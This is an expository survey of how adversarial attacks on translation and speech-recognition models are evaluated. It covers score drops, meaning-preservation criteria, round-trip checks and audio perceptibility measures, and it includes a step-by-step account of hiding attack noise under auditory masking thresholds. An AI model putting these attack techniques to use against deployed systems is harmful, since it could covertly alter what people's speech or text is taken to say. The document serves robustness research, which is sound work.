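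Comparing the model's new output with its earlier output requires no human translator and detects every change, but it counts improvements as damage. Using a human reference instead avoids this problem but misses changes in sentences that the model had already translated differently from the reference.

### From a score to a success rate

A success rate is the share of inputs whose scores fall by more than a chosen threshold. For translation, a common threshold is a fall in BLEU of more than half. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of 71.79% by this rule against an English-to-French model. It also plots the rate for other thresholds, and more than 90% of the altered sentences lowered BLEU by over 30%. Both rates are equally correct descriptions of the same attack.

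The success rate and the average fall are closely related. Let $s(\theta)$ be the share of inputs whose scores fall by at least the fraction $\theta$. If no score rises, the average relative decrease is

$$\overline{\text{RD}}=\int_0^1 s(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

the area under the curve of success rates. A single point on the curve says little about the area. If every sentence loses 45% of its BLEU score, the success rate at the 50% threshold is zero. If 45% of sentences lose everything and the rest lose nothing, the success rate is 45%. The average is the same in both cases. This is a good argument for publishing the whole curve, as Zinkovich and colleagues did for their paraphrase attack.

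The result of the 50% rule also depends heavily on which score it uses. All four kitchen transcripts, even the misspelling, count as successes under smoothed BLEU because they score below 50, but only the empty transcript counts as one under chrF.

At the other extreme, a threshold of zero counts any fall in the score as a success, so random noise often succeeds too, as it did in Guo and colleagues' test. For a fair comparison, the random changes should be as large as the attack's.

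The random baseline should also get as many attempts as the attack. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' relaxed attack draws 100 altered versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the lowest BLEU. If each random change had a 5% chance of meeting some criterion, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would meet it 99.4% of the time.

Random changes can be a hard baseline to beat. Burnyshev and colleagues compared random letter changes with two more elaborate attacks. One chose new words by gradient, and the other trained an extra network to predict BLEU and used its gradient to lower the prediction. They scored each attack by subtracting the similarity between the two translations from the similarity between the original and altered inputs, so a positive score means that the output changed more than the input. With similarity measured by BLEU, the random changes scored 0.20, the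 gradient attack 0.11 and the attack on predicted BLEU 0.08. Targeting predicted BLEU therefore gave no advantage over scrambling letters, although any reader would notice scrambled inputs such as "arCs egt myna".

Some attacks aim to leave the output unchanged. *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (2019) replaces words in the source sentence while trying to keep the translation the same, to show that the model is insensitive to changes that should affect its output. Strictly, such an attack succeeds only if the translation is identical, but the paper argues that a measure based on BLEU is more suitable. It also counts replacements, because an attack can raise its success rate by replacing fewer words. The number of changes matters for ordinary attacks too, since they can usually do more damage by changing more of the input.

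### When the attack aims at its own measure

The TransFool algorithm translates the sentence as it alters it and stops as soon as BLEU falls to 40% of its original value. The relaxed attack keeps the lowest-scoring of 100 samples. Both methods therefore select for low BLEU, which can result from a bad translation or from BLEU underestimating the translation's quality. Because selection favours both, the final BLEU score overstates the damage.

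A score that the search did not use gives a fairer estimate. On the same English-to-French model, the relaxed attack lowered BLEU by 68% but chrF by only 26%. In the same comparison, an adapted version of Seq2Sick, Cheng and colleagues' attack, lowered BLEU by 21% and chrF by 16%. The relaxed attack therefore did more than three times as much damage as the adapted Seq2Sick by BLEU, but only about 1.6 times as much by chrF.

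Selection explains only part of the gap between 68% and 26%, because chrF falls more slowly than BLEU in any case. For TransFool, BLEU fell by 57% and chrF by 23%. Changing "turn off the kitchen light" to "turn on the kitchen light" happens to produce the same falls, with smoothed BLEU dropping from 100 to 43 and chrF from 100 to 77. Judging by these two scores alone, an attack that "destroys" more than half of a translation's BLEU score may have got only one word in five wrong.

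Designers of translation systems have the same problem, since many systems now generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and said that a human evaluation would replace it. (WMT is the yearly machine translation conference where researchers compare systems and scores.) *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) shows that choosing translations by COMET, a neural network score trained on human ratings, distorts the normal relation between COMET and chrF.

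The second score should also be of a different kind from the first. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* notes that neural scores correlate strongly because they have similar training data and designs. If an attack exploits a blind spot in one, the others may well have the same blind spot.

### Scores that try to measure meaning

Overlap scores can't recognise that "lamp" is a reasonable substitute for "light". BERTScore tries to do so by comparing vectors. A pretrained language model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are the vectors of the reference and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ those of the output, recall is

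$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(u_i,v_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Precision starts from the output's vectors instead, and the final score combines the two.

A simpler method, which works for transcripts as well as translations, represents each whole text as one vector $e$ and calculates a semantic distance, $1-\cos(e_{\text{output}},e_{\text{reference}})$. A good sentence encoder should place the kitchen paraphrase close to the original request, but it may also place the reversal close, because people use "on" and "off" in much the same contexts and models learn their vectors from contexts.

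COMET learns directly from people's judgements. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives its form: the thesis writes the score for a source sentence $s$, an output $h$ and a reference $r$ as

$$\text{COMET}(s,h,r)=f_\theta\big(\text{enc}(s),\text{enc}(h),\text{enc}(r)\big).$$

The encoder enc turns each text into a vector, and the network $f_\theta$ turns the three vectors into one number. Training minimises the average squared difference between this number and the human rating of the same translation.

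Learned scores have done well on ordinary translations. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) gives its conclusion in its subtitle, "Stop Using BLEU". *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists two versions of COMET that need no reference translation, whose correlations with human ratings are 0.986 and 0.905.

BLEU and chrF can look nearly as good under favourable conditions. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.94, and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, at 0.97. But the correlations were based on only seven samples, from languages chosen to cover a wide range of translation quality, and almost any score can tell a very bad translation from a very good one.

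A high correlation across whole translation systems shows that a score ranks systems well, but an attack paper has to judge single sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 16 language pairs. Large language models acting as judges were best at ranking systems. On single segments, the top three groups were YiSi-1 (a vector-based score similar to BERTScore), chrF and BERTScore, ahead of the trained scores that had led in recent years. The organisers call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. It is at least a reason not to assume that a newer score is better at deciding whether a particular attack succeeded.

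Lavie and colleagues also report that automatic scores are still too high for fluent text that has nothing to do with the source, and that they are unstable on very poor or unusual outputs. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses, because attacks produce these kinds of text. For example, when Whisper turned a sentence about a late train into a subtitle credit, the output was fluent and irrelevant.

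Human raters have a better scale for such cases. In one of the two methods used at WMT25, raters mark the errors and subtract one point for each minor error and five for each major one. A rater would presumably count "of" for "off" as minor and "on" for "off" as major. Automatic systems still have trouble finding errors and judging their severity.

Most tests of these scores use the normal output of translation systems. Michel and colleagues instead asked people to rate attacked translations, and found that chrF matched their ratings best among three overlap scores. Burnyshev and colleagues' comparison shows that the choice of score can change the conclusion. By chrF, random letter changes altered the output considerably more than the input (a difference of 0.25). By BERTScore, the difference was −0.01, which would mean that the attack had no disproportionate effect.

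BERTScore is the one score here designed to measure meaning, but the inputs were English and the outputs Russian, so the calculation subtracts a score in one language from a score in the other. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine translation scores on texts of controlled quality and found a bias between languages, which made averages across languages disagree with human judgement. A difference of zero between an English and a Russian score may therefore not mean equal damage.

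### What recent attack papers report

Researchers still use the relative decrease in BLEU and chrF to measure attacks on translation systems. Wang and colleagues attacked the online services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu in 2025 and reported both decreases, along with the similarity between the original and altered inputs, which is essential for comparing attacks. On English-to-Chinese translation by Baidu, a rival method called PROTES lowered both scores by 68%, while the best version of Wang and colleagues' own attack lowered them by 60%. But PROTES also changed the inputs much more, with a similarity of 0.67 compared with 0.87 for their attack.

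Their results also show that these percentages are hard to compare across papers. TransFool lowered BLEU by 57% and chrF by 23% in its original English-to-French test, but lowered each by 21% against Google Translate in the same direction. The systems and test sentences were different, and perhaps the BLEU settings were too, so the drop from 57% to 21% does not measure how much more robust Google's system is.

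WER and the character error rate remain the usual measures for speech, but some researchers have begun to look at sounds. One can apply the error-rate formula to phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, instead of words. This would still not distinguish the two errors in the kitchen example. The request has 15 phonemes in a British pronunciation, and "of" and "on" each differ from "off" by one consonant, so both errors give a rate of 7%.

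Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings of 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as one of 16 target phrases. They describe typical distortions, such as vowels that drift towards the middle of the mouth and consonants that change into others. They also tested whether a speaker-recognition system still matched the altered recordings to the right person, a side effect that transcript scores cannot measure. At a threshold that accepts one impostor in a thousand, the system matched every speaker correctly when the target was "yes" or "open the door", but only 44% of them when the target was a long sentence about a wizard and boxes of quartz.

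Dar and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the sounds in the target phrase, and say that hissing consonants such as "s" and "sh" are especially unstable. Their figures support this only weakly, because the same system still recognised 99% of the speakers when the target was "shhh she sees the sea fish". The length of the phrase and the loudness of the added noise explain the pattern at least as well.

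## Whether the correct output has changed

The scores in the previous section compare the system's output for an altered input with a text for the original input, either a human reference or the system's own earlier output. This comparison is fair only if the alteration does not change the correct output. Suppose a translation system receives "turn off the kitchen light", for which the French reference is "éteins la lumière de la cuisine". If an attacker changes "off" to "on" and the system writes "allume la lumière de la cuisine", the output no longer matches the reference, but it correctly translates the altered sentence.

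Michel and colleagues made this point the centre of their account of attacks on translation. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. A system is at fault when its output is wrong for the input it received.
2. If the altered sentence means the same as the original, the old reference is still a correct translation. A system that translated the original well and now strays far from that meaning is at fault.
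3. If the altered sentence means something else, the old reference may be wrong for it, and distance from that reference is no evidence of a fault.
4. Many word substitutions change the meaning.
5. A fall in the output's score therefore proves nothing until someone has checked the input.

They conclude that an altered sentence should count as adversarial only if it keeps the original's meaning while its translation loses it.

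Choosing replacement words with nearby vectors does not prevent substitutions from changing a sentence's meaning, as Cheng and colleagues noted. In an example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), three supposed synonyms replace words in a Chinese sentence about technology promoting development in Asia, Europe and America. One of them turns "high and new technologies" into "high-level leadership". A recurrent network translated the new sentence accurately, except that it left out America, as it had when translating the original. The translation's BLEU score against the original reference still fell from 39.20 to 2.86, which most success criteria would count as a successful attack.

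The opposite error is an output that stays the same when it should have changed. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from October 2020 in which Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for an English sentence about Biden winning the election and for a version with "lost" instead. Michel and colleagues' criterion excludes this case because the source meaning changed, even though the mistranslation is a bad one. The old reference translation is usable only if the source meaning is preserved, but a translation can be wrong either way.

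Attacks on speech recognition usually leave the correct output unchanged. Quiet noise doesn't alter the words the speaker said, so the reference transcript stays correct as long as people still hear the same words.

### Source similarity plus target damage

Michel and colleagues turned the argument into a measurement. Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the reference and $f$ the translation system. A score $s_{src}$ between 0 and 1 measures how similar $x'$ is to $x$, and a score $s_{tgt}$ measures how similar a translation is to the reference. The damage $d_{tgt}$ is the relative decrease in $s_{tgt}$ after the attack, with any improvement counted as zero, and the sum of source similarity and damage is

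$$\mathcal{S}=s_{src}(x,x')+d_{tgt}.$$

An attack succeeds when $\mathcal{S}>1$, or equivalently when $d_{tgt}>1-s_{src}$, so the translation must lose more meaning than the source sentence did. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both terms and using the sum only where a single number is necessary. They also suggest adapting the terms to keyword attacks, so that an attacker who wants "arrest" in the output gets no credit for writing it into the input.

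They tested three attacks on systems that translate Czech, German and French into English. Each attack used gradients to change three words per sentence. The attacks differed only in which replacements they allowed. The letter-swap attack swaps neighbouring letters inside a word to produce one that isn't in the system's vocabulary. If no swap works, it repeats the last letter. The table gives the chrF results for a Czech-to-English LSTM with a whole-word vocabulary and illustrates the replacements with a French sentence ("Why do this?").

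| Allowed replacement | "Pourquoi faire cela ?" becomes | Source similarity | Damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | "construisant faire cela ?" ("building") | 0.701 | 0.254 | 0.955 |
| One of the ten nearest words | "interrogez faire cela ?" ("interrogate") | 0.781 | 0.150 | 0.931 |
| The same word with letters swapped | "Puorquoi faire cela ?" | 0.827 | 0.241 | 1.068 |

Unrestricted word replacement damages the output most, but it also changes the source sentence most. When both effects are counted, only the letter swaps succeed. The results are similar across the twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary that Michel and colleagues tested. The average sum is above 1 in all twelve for letter swaps, in one (at 1.005) for unrestricted replacement, and in none for replacement with the nearest words.

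The letter swaps have an advantage against whole-word systems, which replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol. A misspelling that a person can easily read therefore removes the word from the network's input. The letter swaps did less damage against a Czech-to-English LSTM that splits rare words into pieces, 0.187 instead of 0.241, but the sum was still 1.045.

### Do the scores agree with people?

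All of this assumes that chrF is a reasonable measure of meaning. To test that assumption, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 0 means that the meaning is completely different or one sentence is meaningless, a 2 that some key information differs, and a 4 that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. For a 5, both sentences must also be well formed. Two people rated each pair, and a third resolved disagreements.

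The raters saw 900 pairs of French source sentences, each made up of an original and an altered version. 300 pairs came from each attack, and equal numbers of pairs had one, two and three changed words. The raters also saw 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a reference and a translation. Of these translations, 900 came from altered sentences and 300 from unaltered ones. The table gives the correlations between the ratings and three scores. METEOR is a word-matching score that also gives credit for shared stems and synonyms.

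| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French sources, any word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French sources, nearest words | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French sources, letter swaps | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF comes out best throughout, although its lead over METEOR in English is not statistically significant. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, adds that chrF does more than count edits. Among French sentences with exactly one changed word, it still correlates with the ratings at 0.486, compared with about 0.35 for the other two scores.

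chrF is the best of the three metrics, but its correlation of 0.586 with the ratings means that it accounts for only about a third of their variation (0.586 squared is 0.34), and a quarter in English. The correlation is weakest for letter swaps, the attack that the framework ranks first.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. We can't use 78 as a test of preserved meaning without also knowing how many pairs with a changed meaning score above it. The reversed kitchen request scores 77, and the same one-word change in a longer sentence would score higher.

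One of the paper's examples shows how the target score can fail. Letter swaps in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation omits the month and is ungrammatical, but the measured damage is zero, presumably because the reference translation begins with "This is". The paper lists the attack as unsuccessful.

### Training on altered sentences

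If a changed meaning makes the old reference wrong, then training on such pairs should teach a system bad translations. Michel and colleagues checked this with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data. The loss for each sentence becomes

$$L'=(1-\alpha)\,L(x,y)+\alpha\,L(x',y),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss. The reference $y$ is the same in both terms. At $\alpha=1$ the network sees only altered sentences. These are the results for the French-to-English LSTM with whole words:

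| Training data | chrF on unaltered test sentences | Fall in chrF under letter-swap attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 55.67 | 23.6% |
| Any-word replacements, $\alpha=1$ | 53.39 | 25.7% |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha=1$ | 55.60 | 15.7% |
| Any-word replacements, $\alpha=0.5$ | 55.55 | 24.9% |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha=0.5$ | 55.88 | 16.1% |

Training only on unrestricted replacements lowered the system's score on ordinary sentences by 2.3 points and made it slightly more vulnerable. Training on letter swaps barely lowered the score and cut the damage by a third. The lower score on ordinary sentences fits well with the argument that unrestricted replacements can change the correct output, since a network trained on "building do this?" paired with "Why do this?" is learning from a wrong answer.

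This network treats all misspelt words alike, so training on them resembles word dropout, a technique that hides random words during training, as Michel and colleagues remark. The good result with letter swaps may therefore come partly from this similarity and not from preserved meaning. The robustness figures come from the same kind of attack that one of the systems had trained on, so they don't show that the system resists other kinds.

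### Where the sum goes wrong

An alteration that leaves the source similarity at 0.98 and lowers the target score by 3% has a sum of 1.01. It counts as a success even though the translation is hardly worse than before, because the sum measures the damage relative to the size of the change.

The kitchen request causes more serious trouble. By chrF, "turn on the kitchen light" has a similarity of 0.768 to the original. Suppose the system at first produced the French reference exactly, and then correctly wrote "allume" for "éteins". The chrF of its output drops from 100 to 75, so the damage is 0.250, and

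$$\mathcal{S}=0.768+0.250=1.018 .$$

A perfect translation of a reversed request therefore counts as a successful attack, which is the very case that motivated the framework.

The two terms, input similarity and output damage, need not share a scale, as in Burnyshev and colleagues' comparison of English inputs with Russian outputs. "Off" and "on" are short and share a letter, while "éteins" and "allume" are longer, so the same change of meaning lowers the similarity score more in French. The threshold makes sense when both terms use the same scale. Human raters would presumably give the reversed request a 2 out of 5, or 0.4, for similarity to the original, and the new French sentence a 2 against the old reference. The damage is then a fall from 5 to 2, or 0.6, and the sum is exactly 1, just short of success. Michel and colleagues deliberately left the choice of similarity score open, so this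 objection applies more to using chrF in the framework than to the framework itself.

*Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the requirement with two thresholds, one for source similarity and one for the fall in the target score. The second threshold stops a trivial fall from counting, but neither can correct a poor similarity score. Since chrF rates the harmless kitchen paraphrase below the reversed request, any source threshold that rejects the reversal also rejects the paraphrase.

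chrF may also favour letter swaps, since a swapped word keeps most of its character sequences and a synonym may keep none. Michel and colleagues reply that METEOR does rate the nearest-word attack as better at preserving the source in Czech and German, though not in French, and that chrF agrees better with human raters even on the nearest-word sentences. This reply only partly meets the objection. If chrF gave every letter-swapped sentence ten points too many, its correlation with the ratings within each attack would stay exactly the same, but the comparison between attacks would be wrong. The average human rating for each attack would be a more direct test.

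More recent work mostly measures similarity with vectors or with a language model. Wang and colleagues use a vector-similarity threshold of 0.94 as a signal to stop making changes, so the last version can fall below it. This may be why the average similarity in their test on Baidu was only 0.87. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla language models, also uses a vector threshold, but acknowledges that the vectors can overstate similarity for very short utterances and that people have not yet confirmed that the successful attacks preserve meaning.

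In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model rates how similar the altered text is to the original, from 1 to 10. Raising the required rating keeps the two texts closer but can reduce the number of successful attacks.

*LBA* (2026), on attacks against text classifiers, tests whether the correct answer has changed more directly than a measure of similar wording does. It has GPT-4o label each altered text and reports how often this label matches the true one. The equivalent for translation would be to ask whether the old reference is still a correct translation of the altered sentence. However, the alteration may fool the judge too.

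### Doing without the old reference

Another way out is to stop using the old reference. Zhang and colleagues translate each output back into the source language with a second system, $g$, and compare every sentence with its own round trip:

$$E(x,x')=\text{sim}\big(x,\,g(f(x))\big)-\text{sim}\big(x',\,g(f(x'))\big).$$

An attack succeeds if $E$ exceeds a threshold, provided that the system translated the original well and the round trip preserved the original. A correct translation of "high-level leadership" should come back as "high-level leadership", so the change of meaning does not distort the score. The measure can also detect the election error, because a sentence with "lost" would come back with "won".

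Their attack replaced 20% of the words in Chinese sentences and searched for the replacements that maximized $E$. Against a recurrent translator, the round-trip BLEU score fell by 94% on average, compared with 43% for words chosen at random. The 94% probably overstates the damage, because the search selected replacements using this same score. The results on online systems are better evidence, because the search did not use those systems. Sentences made to fool the recurrent network lowered the round-trip score from 41.8 to 18.6 for Baidu and from 38.2 to 15.5 for Bing.

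A failed round trip may also be the fault of the return journey. In an example from Lai and colleagues, an attack changes "huge" to "light" in a Chinese sentence. The system under attack translates the new sentence well, and then the backward system garbles it. Their solution is to send the English output on a round trip of its own, into Chinese and back. With $y'=f(x')$, they measure

$$d_{src}=\frac{\text{sim}(x,g(f(x)))-\text{sim}(x',g(f(x')))}{\text{sim}(x,g(f(x)))}, \qquad d_{back}=\frac{\text{sim}(y,f(g(y)))-\text{sim}(y',f(g(y')))}{\text{sim}(y,f(g(y)))},$$

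and accept an attack only if $d_{src}$ is large and $d_{back}$ is small. If the English output survives its trip, the backward system can evidently handle it, so the damage must have happened in the original translation.

This filter removed about 10% of the examples as fakes. Lai and colleagues then trained an English-to-French system on the remaining ones and tested it on noisy text from the web. Its BLEU score was 36.36, compared with 35.73 after training without the filter and 35.02 with no adversarial training. The filter makes mistakes. The English output's round trip ends with the system under attack, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that if the system fails at that step, the filter removes a genuine example. Their threshold for $d_{src}$ was only 0.01 in the Chinese-to-English experiments, so a relative fall of just over 1% was enough to exceed it.

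Round trips can hide errors too. If a system leaves a difficult word untranslated and the backward system copies it, the reconstruction is perfect.

Lai and colleagues also changed the reference translation along with the source sentence. When their method replaced "support" with "oppose" in a Chinese sentence about government measures, it made the same replacement in the English reference. Because each altered sentence has its own reference, it doesn't need to keep the original's meaning. But a language model proposes both replacements, so the reliability of the new reference depends on that model.

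Quality estimation does not use reference translations. A quality-estimation model takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts how highly a human would rate the translation. For an adversarial input, the source is the altered sentence, so the score does not depend on the original.

### Text written to be hard to translate

With good quality estimation, researchers can search for any text that a system translates badly, even if it doesn't resemble an existing sentence. They want such texts because current systems make so few mistakes on ordinary test sentences that the tests barely distinguish one system from another.

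*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a text and its translation and has it rewrite the text to be harder to translate. It repeats this for ten steps and keeps the version with the worst estimated translation. By one quality estimator, the average score fell from 90 out of 100 for the starting texts to 68. The average fell to 45 when the language model wrote its own text from scratch, but in that case there was no original meaning to preserve.

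*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing sentence, but its method doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A news item about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Human raters gave translations of the altered texts 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for translations of the unaltered texts, and the confidence intervals overlap. The grammar score of the English texts fell from 4.0 to 2.4, so the method seems to have damaged the English more than the translations.

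Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (September 2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, got a clearer result by training the language model that rewrites the text. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, produces several rewrites of an English text, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes the higher-scoring rewrites more likely. The main reward is for a fall in estimated translation quality, with smaller rewards for correct grammar and for similarity to the original in length and meaning.

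The reward for preserving meaning is weak. A rewrite receives it if its vector similarity to the original is at least 0.70, and receives a penalty otherwise. With the paper's weights, the two outcomes differ by 0.8 reward points, which is also the reward for lowering estimated translation quality by 0.16. A rewrite that loses the meaning can therefore still score higher overall if it makes the translation bad enough. Zogaj and colleagues state that faithfulness was not an explicit objective. They had tried a reward that rose steadily with similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits.

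The estimated quality of Italian translations fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on the test set used for training, and from 0.74 to 0.54 on the previous year's test set, which the rewriter had not seen. Without the training, the same language model left quality almost unchanged. Longer training made the translations even worse, but the texts degenerated, and one late version produced the word pair "high high" 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version.

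They then asked ten native speakers of German to rate English texts and their German translations from 1 to 100. The texts came from 50 source segments, with 300 ratings for each version:

| Version | Grammar | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 69.75 | 67.10 | 56.51 |
| Rewrite without training | 74.79 | 64.43 | 57.56 |
| Rewrite after training | 67.13 | 60.01 | 41.29 |

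Translation quality fell by 15 points, naturalness by 7 and grammar by less than 3. The trained model's ungrammatical rewrites were not noticeably harder to translate than its grammatical ones, so bad English alone doesn't explain the result. The rewriter was trained only on Italian translations, which makes the effect in German more convincing.

The raters did not judge whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, and the paper's example suggests that it may not. The original mocks an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people", which means selling luxury to ordinary people, but the rewrite describes "slumming it with the common folk", which means joining them. The change doesn't matter for this study because the raters compared each translation with the rewritten text.

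A bad translation of a new text supports a different claim from a bad translation of an altered sentence that keeps its meaning. For the altered sentence, the good translation of the original serves as a control, because it shows that the system could handle the content before an irrelevant change made it fail. A new text has no such control, so a bad translation may point to a weak system or to a text full of idioms that a professional would also struggle with. A human translation of each new text, rated in the same way, would help to distinguish these two cases.

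Zouhar and colleagues' results give a partial answer, because they tested each text on systems other than the one it was written to defeat. Google's Gemma 3 model scored 89 on the starting texts, 55 on texts written from scratch to defeat it, and between 65 and 69 on texts written to defeat one of three other systems. Some 60 to 70% of its drop in score therefore came from difficulty that also affects the other systems, and the rest from its own weaknesses. These texts are adversarial in that someone searched for them to make a system fail, but they mostly measure the difficulty of the text, which is not what a small change to an easy sentence tests.

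## Whether a person would notice the change

A person may hear that something is wrong with an altered recording even when its correct transcript is unchanged. Researchers use "imperceptible" for three different properties and sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Suppose an attacker adds noise to a recording of "turn off the kitchen light". The change is small if a number calculated from the two recordings stays below some limit. It is undetectable if a listener can't tell the altered recording from an unaltered one. It is harmless to the message if the listener still writes down the right words, even if they hear a hiss. An undetectable change is also harmless to the message, but a small change may be detectable, since a faint click in a silent pause is easy to hear. Fairly strong noise can go unheard beneath louder speech.

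In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked image systems as well as speech recognisers. They called the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of two images "perceptibility", and when it fell from 0.0093 to 0.0048 they described the change as up to 50% less perceptible. But this number measures the size of the change, and halving it need not halve what a viewer notices.

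### Norms and decibels

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, which in the usual 16-bit format lie between −32,768 and 32,767. Let $x$ be the original recording and $\delta$ the noise that the attacker adds. The maximum-amplitude norm and the Euclidean norm of the noise are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

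Neither norm depends on how loud the speech is. Two measures in decibels (dB) do. The relative level compares the peak of the noise with the peak of the speech, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares their Euclidean norms:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\lVert x\rVert_\infty}, \qquad \text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}.$$

A factor of ten in amplitude is 20 dB, and a factor of two is about 6 dB. Quiet noise has a strongly negative relative level but a high SNR, so the signs are easy to confuse.

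For example, one second of speech with 16,000 samples, a peak of 10,000 and a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,500 has a Euclidean norm of $1{,}500\times\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 190,000. The table compares a steady hiss, which changes every sample by 100 up or down, with a click, which changes 160 samples (a hundredth of a second) by 1,000.

| Added noise | Maximum amplitude | Euclidean norm | Relative level | SNR |
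|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss | 100 | 12,649 | −40 dB | 23.5 dB |
| Click | 1,000 | 12,649 | −20 dB | 23.5 dB |

The two perturbations have the same SNR, but the click is 20 dB louder by relative level. The choice of norm also affects how an attacker can distribute the noise. Szurley and Kolter (2019) point out in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* that a Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the noise in a few places, whereas a maximum-amplitude limit allows equally large changes throughout the recording.

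In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) list limits of 100 and 400 on the perturbation's maximum amplitude in earlier attacks, and call a limit of 500 fairly perceptible. In the example recording, 500 corresponds to a relative level of −26 dB. Earlier papers conventionally treated anything below −32 dB, about a fortieth of the speech's peak amplitude, as acceptable.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, questioned this convention. Their demonstration page has recordings at several levels, and they report that listeners can easily detect the noise even when the relative level is low. They also rated four clips at −25, −30, −32 and −35 dB with their own measure and got −9, −13, −7 and −8 dB, so the loudest clip by the usual measure is the second quietest by theirs.

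Peak levels are misleading partly because speech has pauses. If the background in a pause has an amplitude of 50, the hiss in the table is 6 dB louder than anything else at that moment, although it is 40 dB below the loudest syllable. Vadillo and Santana's measure accounts for where in a recording a change is easiest to detect. In the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, Vadillo suggests that different kinds of sound will probably need different measures.

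### Hiding noise under louder sound

People hear best between about 2,000 and 5,000 vibrations per second, where they can detect sounds as faint as rustling leaves. Near the lowest and highest frequencies they can hear, sounds must be much more intense to be noticed. A loud sound also makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding the masked parts of a recording, and an attacker can add noise where it would be masked.

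Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculated a masking threshold as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and calculate how much power each window has at each frequency, in decibels.
2. Find the maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are audible on their own and stronger than everything close to them.
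3. For each masker, estimate how far it raises the hearing threshold at neighbouring frequencies.
4. Combine these curves with the threshold for silence.

The result is a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every frequency $k$ in every window. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the added noise, the masking loss for a window of $N$ samples is

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}.$$

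Noise below the threshold adds nothing to the loss. Suppose a window had only three frequencies, with thresholds of 55, 40 and 30 dB, and the noise had levels of 50, 35 and 33 dB. Only the last exceeds its threshold, by 3 dB, so the loss is $3/3=1$. The 50 dB noise is by far the strongest, but it doesn't add to the loss because it is below its 55 dB threshold.

The attack minimises $\ell_{net}+\alpha\,\ell_\theta$, where $\ell_{net}$ is low when the recogniser produces the attacker's sentence. Qin and colleagues found it hard to push large noise under the threshold from the start, so they worked in two stages. They first looked for noise with a small maximum amplitude that fooled the recogniser, ignoring masking. Then they removed the amplitude limit and added the masking loss, $\ell_\theta$. Every 20 steps they raised $\alpha$ if the attack still worked, and every 50 steps they lowered it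 if the attack had stopped working. All 1,000 of their attacks produced exactly the attacker's sentence.

The masking loss is a penalty rather than a strict limit, so some noise may stay above the threshold. The threshold is also an estimate, because nobody knows in advance how loudly a listener will play the recording.

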